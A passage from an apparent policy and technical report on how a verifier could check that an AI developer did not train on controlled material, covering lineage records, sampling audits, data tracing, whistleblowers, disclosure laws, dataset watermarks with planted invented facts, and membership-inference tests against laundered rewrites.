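The tool field needs a hash because a name is easy to change. The House committees' report warns that companies can download a model, adapt it and pass it on under a new name. The record also needs the full prompt because an operator could paste a second document into it. Even with the right parent and a harmless prompt, the model may add facts from memory unless it is a clean generator.

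Storage would cost little. At 500 bytes per record, records for the 17.5 billion documents in a corpus the size of Yandex's would fill about 9 terabytes, an eighth of the space the corpus itself takes up. Engineering would cost more, because a single script that writes text outside the system would leave a gap in the log. Bloomfield and colleagues note that audit logs have to cover every tool and storage system consistently, and that institutions often resist them because they see them as an administrative burden.

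The lineage record also begins only when the developer collects a text. For the pond article, that is when the crawler fetches the leaflet. The record doesn't include what the leaflet's author had read, so it covers rewriting by the developer but not by people on the open web.

### Quarantining text without a known parent

Some text will arrive with no record of its source. The developer could store it outside the training corpus until someone finds the source or the verifier approves the text after a closer review.

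The rule needs an exception for ordinary web pages, since almost none come with a list of sources. A developer could accept pages that its own crawler fetched and quarantine purchased collections, files that staff added by hand and synthetic datasets without source identifiers. MultiSynt/MT, the translated corpus in 36 languages, would pass because every row identifies the English page it came from.

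KORMo's corpus includes a trillion-token synthetic dataset that has no list of individual source documents. Quarantining this dataset would remove more than a quarter of the corpus. The developers could generate a replacement with proper records, but they would have to run a language model over an enormous amount of text again. A verifier should expect developers to ask for exemptions for older datasets, and each exemption would leave the corpus with text whose sources nobody knows.

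Quarantine also depends on staff not inventing parent sources to get useful data released. The more text the rule holds back, the more tempted they will be to do so.

### Checking a sample of the records

The verifier can test a record by running the recorded tool on the recorded parent text with the same prompt and random seed, then comparing the result with the logged text. The two may not match exactly even if the record is accurate, because small differences between processors may change one word, and the text can diverge from there. Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling this variation.

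Some transformations cannot be repeated. A developer that used another company's generator may not have its weights, and the company may have withdrawn that version. A verifier also cannot re-run a human translation. An agreement could limit the amount of such text and require experts to review a larger share of it than of other text.

The formula for sampling laundered documents also applies to records. If 2% of the records list no true parent and the verifier recognises every such record it checks, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The size of the corpus barely matters, so a small sample is enough to test for widespread bad record-keeping. But 2% of a billion records is 20 million documents, and laundering may involve far fewer.

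| Records without a true parent, in a billion | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 24 | about 117 million |

The first two checks are feasible, but the last would mean repeating about 12% of all the transformations. For the web text that models rephrased for Trinity, repeating even 1% would mean generating 65 billion tokens.

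The calculation also assumes that a false parent is obvious, but a bad record might name a real public page on the same subject. That record will pass if the verifier only confirms that the page exists and looks relevant. If nine in ten of the bad records have a plausible parent like this, the chance that a sample of 150 exposes a problem falls from 95% to about 26%.

Re-running the transformation is a better test, because the recorded model is unlikely to produce the same text from the wrong page. Where that isn't possible, a reviewer can compare the two texts claim by claim. If the digest includes the fact that Tolbury's clock runs four minutes fast, but the clock isn't mentioned in the supposed parent, the fact came from somewhere else. This comparison will raise false alarms, because models often add harmless facts when they rewrite text. It is still more informative than checking that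 a parent exists, so a verifier with a limited budget should probably test fewer records this way rather than many superficially.

### Tracing data to its origin

A lineage record is the developer's own account, so the verifier also needs evidence from outside the company. Under the tracing that Baker and colleagues propose, a verifier checking a purchased article would ask the vendor for its copy, then ask the vendor's supplier, and so on back to a publisher or an author.

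Longer trails are more likely to break. If an article passes through four companies and each keeps usable records for 90% of its texts, a complete trail will exist only about 66% of the time, assuming the gaps are unrelated. Most broken trails would result from poor record-keeping, so the verifier could not treat each one as a sign of cheating.

Baker and colleagues also caution that a supplier may be compromised. A vendor might confirm a false origin if the developer controls the vendor or an intruder has changed its files. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses a breach at Mercor, which sells datasets written by human experts to leading AI laboratories. Stealing data is different from altering records, but a company that cannot keep intruders out may also fail to notice changes to its records. The verifier should therefore look for a second source, such as an independent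 archive with its own dated copy.

The age rule for public datasets makes tracing easier. A verifier has more reason to trust a dataset that has been public for a long time, because other people hold copies and would notice later changes. A dataset that predates the agreement is also less likely to contain text written to get around it.

The rule would hold back recent research, which developers value most, and an old dataset may still contain controlled knowledge. The age of a travel article about Tolbury is good evidence that nobody planted it for the developer, but the model will still learn the clock's error from it.

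The other difficulty Baker and colleagues raise is synthetic data, which traces back to a generator's prompt and training data instead of an outside publisher. An agreement could avoid part of this problem by accepting synthetic text only if it has a complete lineage record and the verifier can run the generator.

### Asking the people who did the work

Staff may know things that no record contains. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies among six layers of verification. They want the whistleblower programmes to have a narrow scope and to keep reports out of public view. These three layers need less preparation than new hardware because governments already have experience with them.

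Their effectiveness is uncertain, and Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of reporting a violation, a group of twenty will produce at least one report 64% of the time, compared with 14% for a group of three. Language models can now do much of the rewriting that once required a team, so laundering may involve fewer people than earlier kinds of cheating. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a developer would choose the people it trusted most.

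Lineage records can make whistleblowing more useful. An employee may know that a colleague entered the wrong parent for a batch of texts without understanding what the texts contain. If the employee reported the batch number, the verifier could examine those texts instead of drawing a random sample from a billion. The agreement would have to protect employees who report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong, and limit what they could disclose, since a developer might otherwise fear for its trade secrets.

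### Keeping the corpus and its sources

Late reports are of little use if the evidence is gone, and nobody can restore a deleted document from its hash. The agreement should therefore require the developer to keep the training text, the originals of rewritten documents, the prompts and, where possible, the weights of the models that generated text.

The final text of a corpus the size of Yandex's would fit on four 20-terabyte hard disks. The raw pages would take up more space, but a developer that can afford the training run can afford to store them.

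Deciding who keeps the archive is harder. A developer that holds the only copy can remove evidence, but giving the verifier a copy exposes the developer's trade secrets and any controlled knowledge in the archive. One compromise is an encrypted archive that neither side can open alone, with hashes that let the verifier check periodically that the files are intact. EU privacy law also lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, so the parties would need a way to record lawful deletions without letting the developer use them to remove evidence.

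### What the EU summary requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

In the template's section on synthetic data, providers state whether they generated such data for training, or had someone else do so, and which models produced it. That could help a verifier choose which generators to investigate, but the section doesn't list the parent document, prompt or operator for any individual document. A machine-written page that the provider's crawler found on the web would ordinarily count as web data, and rewritten text in a purchased dataset might appear only as part of that dataset.

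A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary that includes the use of synthetic data. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's disclosure names synthetic data as one category among several, and calls early compliance vague.

Scharrenberg and Sun similarly criticize the EU duty because a label such as "web crawl" does not let a copyright holder find a particular work. But they accept that detailed disclosure would be burdensome and could expose trade secrets. The developer xAI has made the trade-secret argument in a court challenge to California's law. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

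A confidential inspection could cover more detail than a public summary because competitors would not see the records. The EU summary was also never meant to enforce a ban on controlled knowledge, so its lack of detail is not an argument against lineage records. Still, these disputes suggest that developers would resist an agreement that required a record for every document.

Orr also objects that a list of a dataset's contents does not explain why the developer chose them, and that documentation written afterwards can make improvised decisions look orderly. Greater detail alone would not solve these problems. An agreement could require staff to record the reason for each large batch of transformations before they run it. If a developer ordered a thousand rewrites of one obscure leaflet, the verifier could compare the recorded reason with what the operator says in an interview.

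## Marking controlled material so that its use can be detected later

Records and interviews depend on people who worked for the developer. The custodian of a restricted document, the organisation that holds it and decides who may read it, can prepare evidence that does not depend on those people. Before giving the document to anyone, the custodian adds a marker, which is a deliberate and recognisable feature. The verifier later tests whether the finished model has learned the marker.

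A custodian can mark a document's wording or its content. To mark the wording, the custodian rephrases the document in one of many equally good ways and records which one. To mark the content, the custodian adds an invented fact, such as that someone called Edda Quill built the Tolbury clock. A wording marker depends on a particular sequence of words, so it mainly shows that a model trained on the marked text itself. An invented fact can also reach a model through a paraphrase or a translation, which usually keeps facts, though a short summary would probably drop it.

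Both kinds of mark rely on a random choice. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added a random string to a set of documents, trained a model on them, and compared how well the model predicted that string with how well it predicted other strings they could have drawn. If a model was not trained on the documents, the real string is no more likely than any of the others to be the one it predicts best. The probability that it would predict the real string better than 999 others by luck, called the p-value, is therefore 1 in 1,000. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes that happened to appear in its training data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

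### Markers in the wording

Random characters look out of place in a report, so later methods hide the random choice in ordinary sentences. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model rephrase each document several times, using a different secret key for each version. At every word, the key and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and software makes the model more likely to choose green words. The resulting versions have the same meaning but different wording. The custodian releases one version and keeps the others private.

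To test a suspect model, the verifier measures its perplexity on every version, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. For document i, the difference is

dᵢ = PPL(released version) − average PPL(private versions)

and over n documents the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the model never trained on the released versions, the differences should average about zero. A strongly negative t means that it predicts the released wording better than luck would explain.

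Rastogi and colleagues marked four benchmarks, mixed them into 6.7 billion tokens of other text and continued training a one-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The test for whether the model had trained on the marked benchmarks gave p-values between 0.0000066 and 0.0007. Rephrasing without secret keys gave a weaker signal, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. On the same model without the extra training, the p-values were between 0.31 and 0.54, so the test gave no false positives.

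*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that needs no private versions. The custodian generates ten paraphrases of a document, measures how predictable each is to a separate "scoring model", and releases one that is about as predictable as the original. Later, the verifier checks whether the released version is more predictable, relative to the original, for the suspect model than for the scoring model. The scoring model must never have been trained on either text.

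SPECTRA was tested on a model with 410 million parameters that had been trained further on the marked documents and five billion tokens of other text. The table shows the p-values with and without that training.

| Marked collection | Model trained on it | Model not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia articles | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Online discussions | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
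| Scientific papers | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The gap between the columns is enormous, but the p-values in the last column are suspiciously low. If they were accurate, an untrained model would score 0.02 or lower only one time in fifty, yet it did so for three of the four collections. The odds of that are about 3 in 100,000 if the collections are independent. SPECTRA's p-values are therefore probably too small in general, and a verifier should not quote 10⁻¹⁷ as the literal odds of innocence. Shetty and colleagues accept only results below 0.0001, because a false accusation would have serious consequences. At that threshold, SPECTRA detected all four collections without a false alarm. STAMP, which they also tested, detected none, and only two at the usual threshold of 0.05.

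### Whether wording markers are ready for use

The best results above come from the developers of each method. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a less encouraging assessment of a related method. That method also uses secret keys and green words, but the verifier checks whether the suspect model's next-word predictions lean towards green words, so the findings don't transfer exactly to STAMP or SPECTRA.

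The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens, including a marked collection of about half a million tokens. A document in a large corpus often appears only once, and after one pass through the collection, the test could not distinguish these models from models trained on an unmarked copy. The signal became clear only after eight or sixteen passes, and it was stronger in models trained from scratch than in a model that had already learned from other text.

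The assessment also found a problem with false alarms. To get a p-value, the researchers ranked the custodian's key against a million random keys. The p-values were accurate on average, but individual keys could mislead, and a custodian testing one suspect with one key cannot rely on errors averaging out. In some experiments, one of the researchers' two keys gave high readings even for models that had never seen text marked with it. They suggest that owners test keys on representative models beforehand and keep the "quiet" ones.

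Access is less of an obstacle for a verifier than for most copyright holders. All three methods need the model's word-by-word predictions or probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, but a developer who submits to replay hands over checkpoints anyway. A verifier could also replace SPECTRA's scoring model with a checkpoint from before the suspected training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test for training on watermarked text that needs only the model's answers, and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a mathematical limit on such a test's rate of false alarms. Both papers concern fine-tuning, which usually uses less text and repeats it more often than the main training run does.

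### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, use made-up facts as the marker. Their main example is Heritage Pie, a dish that doesn't exist. A language model invented the name and listed plausible options for each attribute, such as 50 countries of origin. The researchers picked one option from each list at random, which gave a pie from Argentina containing pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about it.

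To find out whether a model had learned the fact, they compared its loss (its average prediction error) on the true statement with its loss on 1,000 versions that named other countries or ingredients:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

A z-score of −1.7 or lower would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents about the pie, less than 0.1% of the training text, were enough to pass this threshold at every document length tested. Adding more independent attributes strengthened the signal. Whether the planted text stood alone or inside another document made little difference.

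The researchers also took OLMo-7B, a model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it further on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and −4.6 after further training on trivia questions. They then asked the model directly about the pie, 100 times for each attribute, and it answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average.

Data filters could discard a marker before training, so Cui and colleagues ran three kinds of marker through three filters on a sample of 10 million tokens.

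| Filter | Random characters | Repeated passage | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Kept | About half removed | Kept |
| Near-duplicates | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Filter designed to find markers | Detected | Detected | Not detected |

Invented facts did best because the documents about them differ from each other and read like ordinary text.

There is less evidence for very large corpora. The signal weakened as the training text grew from 100 million tokens towards a billion, and Yandex's corpus is 17,500 times larger still. OLMo-7B was also trained on the text about the pie near the end of its training, which probably made the facts easier to recall. Few custodians have a thousand documents in which to plant the same fact.

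Laundering could partly make up for this, because the repetition that teaches a model the controlled knowledge can also teach it the marker. A model needs many varied texts to learn a restricted report, and some of them will repeat the planted fact. EntiGraph, which writes about the names in a document, would probably mention Edda Quill many times.

The verifier can use an invented name without questioning the model, by searching the custody log for it. Nobody else has reason to write about a clockmaker called Edda Quill, so a match would lead to a document derived from the report, in most languages that use the same alphabet. This works only when the rewritten text kept the name, and the digest entry "Tolbury: public clock, +4 min." omitted it.

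### A test with twenty planted facts

Suppose a custodian plants 20 unrelated invented facts across a collection of restricted reports. For each fact, the custodian lists four equally plausible answers and randomly picks one to plant. Before releasing the reports, the custodian gives the verifier a hash of the full list, so that nobody can later accuse the custodian of choosing the answers to fit the model.

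The verifier then asks the finished model 20 multiple-choice questions. A model that never met the facts has a 1 in 4 chance of getting each one right, so it should average five. The probability of k or more right answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(20, j) · 0.25ʲ · 0.75²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right.

| Right answers out of 20 | Probability of at least that many by guessing |
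|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.09% |
| 14 | 0.003% |

If the model gets 12 right, guessing is a poor explanation, because a model that guessed would get at least 12 right less than once in a thousand tests. The verifier should still allow for the number of tests. Among 100 models that never learned from the reports, there is about a 9% chance that at least one gets 12 or more right. Raising the threshold to 14 would reduce this to about 0.3%. Asking the same questions of a model that predates the reports would show whether some planted answers are easier to guess than others.

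A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. A model that learned four of the 20 facts and guessed the rest would reach 12 only about 3% of the time, so the test would almost always miss it. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has learned, as with the invented capitals. And a developer could have used only the reports, or the parts of reports, that contain no planted fact.

A high score is strong evidence that text from the reports reached the model, but it doesn't show how it got there. Someone else may have posted a summary on the web, where the developer's crawler collected it. If the custodian planted different facts in each recipient's copy, the register of recipients could help identify the leak. The verifier could also put the same questions to each of the developer's checkpoints, find where the score jumps, and read the logged documents from that stretch of training.

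The score also does not show whether the model learned the controlled knowledge. A model could know who supposedly built the clock without knowing that it runs fast, or the reverse. A developer who worked out the clock's error from the ferry record would leave no marker.

### Testing without markers

Many restricted documents are already in circulation without markers. For these, the verifier can try membership inference, which tests whether a text is suspiciously familiar to a model. The simplest version uses the loss:

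L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Training on a text lowers the model's loss on that text. But a predictable text has a low loss in any model, so the verifier also needs similar texts to compare against that the model was certainly not trained on.

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a test as its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

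Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text are weak for ordinary training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on a family of open models whose training data is public, using carefully matched texts from inside and outside that data. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and the best results for text from the main training phase were around 0.6. When the two groups of texts differed in other ways, the AUC of some tests changed by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless test look good. A custodian should therefore hold back some reports of the same kind and period for comparison.

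Other text dilutes the signal. When Shetty and colleagues mixed 500 million tokens into the further training of their small model, the best test had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.85. With five billion tokens, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used about 10 billion tokens, and their loss-based tests were still almost always right, though they had only a few models for each way of adding the collection. Their tests probably did better because they judged a whole collection of hundreds of documents at once, so that many faint signals added up. A verifier can therefore detect the use of an archive more easily than the use of a single report.

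### When the developer trained on a rewritten version

In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how well these tests work when a model trains only on rewrites. They had GPT-4o rewrite 200 texts that the model had not seen, then fine-tuned the model on half of the rewrites. They then ran the loss test on the original texts, as an owner who didn't know about the rewriting would.

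The table shows the AUC and the share of used texts that the test detected when set to wrongly flag 5% of unused texts. The first two rows are for Llama 2 and the rest are for Pythia, both with about seven billion parameters.

| Training text | Text given to the test | AUC | Used texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Originals | 1.000 | 100% |
| Rewrites in one particular style | Originals | 0.539 | 4% |
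| Rewrites, average of 23 styles | Originals | 0.637 | 11% |
| Rewrites, average of 23 styles | New rewrites in the inferred style | 0.766 | 26% |
| Rewrites, average of 10 other styles | Originals | 0.627 | 9% |
| Rewrites, average of 10 other styles | New rewrites in the inferred style | 0.755 | 23% |

The fall from 1.000 to 0.539 applies to only one style. On average, the originals retained a faint signal, but it was too weak to support an accusation about any one text.

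To recover some of the signal, Li and colleagues search for the likely style of the rewriting. They start with 23 broad styles, such as news reports, interviews and recipes. A second language model rewrites opening sentences in each style, and the researchers measure how confidently the suspect model continues them. They then rewrite the suspected texts and the comparison texts in the five most promising styles, and keep the one in which the test best separates the two groups. Finally, they refine the rewriting instructions using the suspect model's own continuations. The last row shows that the inferred style need not be exactly right, since none of its ten styles was among the original 23.

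A search like this could produce false evidence by chance, because it keeps whichever style makes the developer look guiltiest. The researchers therefore ran it on a model trained on neither the originals nor any rewrites. After the search, the AUC stayed between 0.44 and 0.50 across four tests and two collections. This is reassuring, but a verifier should repeat the control for every investigation, using a model known not to have been trained on the material in question.

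Even the improved test is unreliable for single texts. Suppose a developer used one in ten of the suspect texts. If the test flags 26% of the texts that were used and 5% of those that weren't, only about 37% of the flagged texts will have been used. Pooling results across many texts helps here as well. Out of a hundred texts, the test should flag about 26 if the developer used them all and about five if it used none.

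The experiments also favoured the verifier because the models went through 100 rewritten texts 30 times during fine-tuning. A main training run may include each text only once among trillions of tokens, so the signal there would probably be much weaker. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) also found that such tests weaken when developers train on reworded text, and concluded that the tests are insufficient as proof on their own. When controlled material may have been laundered, a negative result is therefore very weak evidence that it was not used.

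As with screening, the verifier may also have to reveal the restricted text or a rewrite of it if the model runs on the developer's computers. Asking the model about invented facts avoids this because it reveals only the markers.

### The burden on legitimate readers

Cui and colleagues propose hiding invented facts in web pages where ordinary visitors can't see them, so that only scrapers collect them. This wouldn't work for a restricted report, because its approved readers may copy the text or process it with software, which could pick up the hidden facts. A false statement about who built a clock would waste a historian's time, but a false setting in a repair manual could damage the clock.

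Some kinds of marker make this worse. *SentinelRAG* (2026) describes fictitious entries for databases that language models consult when they answer. The entries include invented warnings in how-to guides and false parameters in software documentation. They produced statistically significant evidence on all six collections tested and rarely interfered with legitimate queries. Even rare interference may be too much, though, when someone is using the material to prepare an experiment.

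Wording markers can introduce errors, even though they don't add deliberate falsehoods. When Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to review marked versions of their own abstracts, the researchers accepted or preferred 28 of the 40, wanted minor edits to 11 and wanted major edits to one. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports that models gave fewer correct facts when software steered their choice of words, even when they had been given the right information. With one common method, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates. The paper's remedies removed around 90% of the loss in accuracy, but an expert would still have to check every figure in a marked technical report against the original.

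A custodian can limit the harm by planting invented facts only in incidental details, such as the name of a meeting room or a supplier, and by promising readers that no measurement, instruction or safety warning is false. Readers would then know that the report contains some invented facts, but not which ones. However, a rewrite that keeps only the technical core will leave out these markers, so the verifier cannot use them to detect it.
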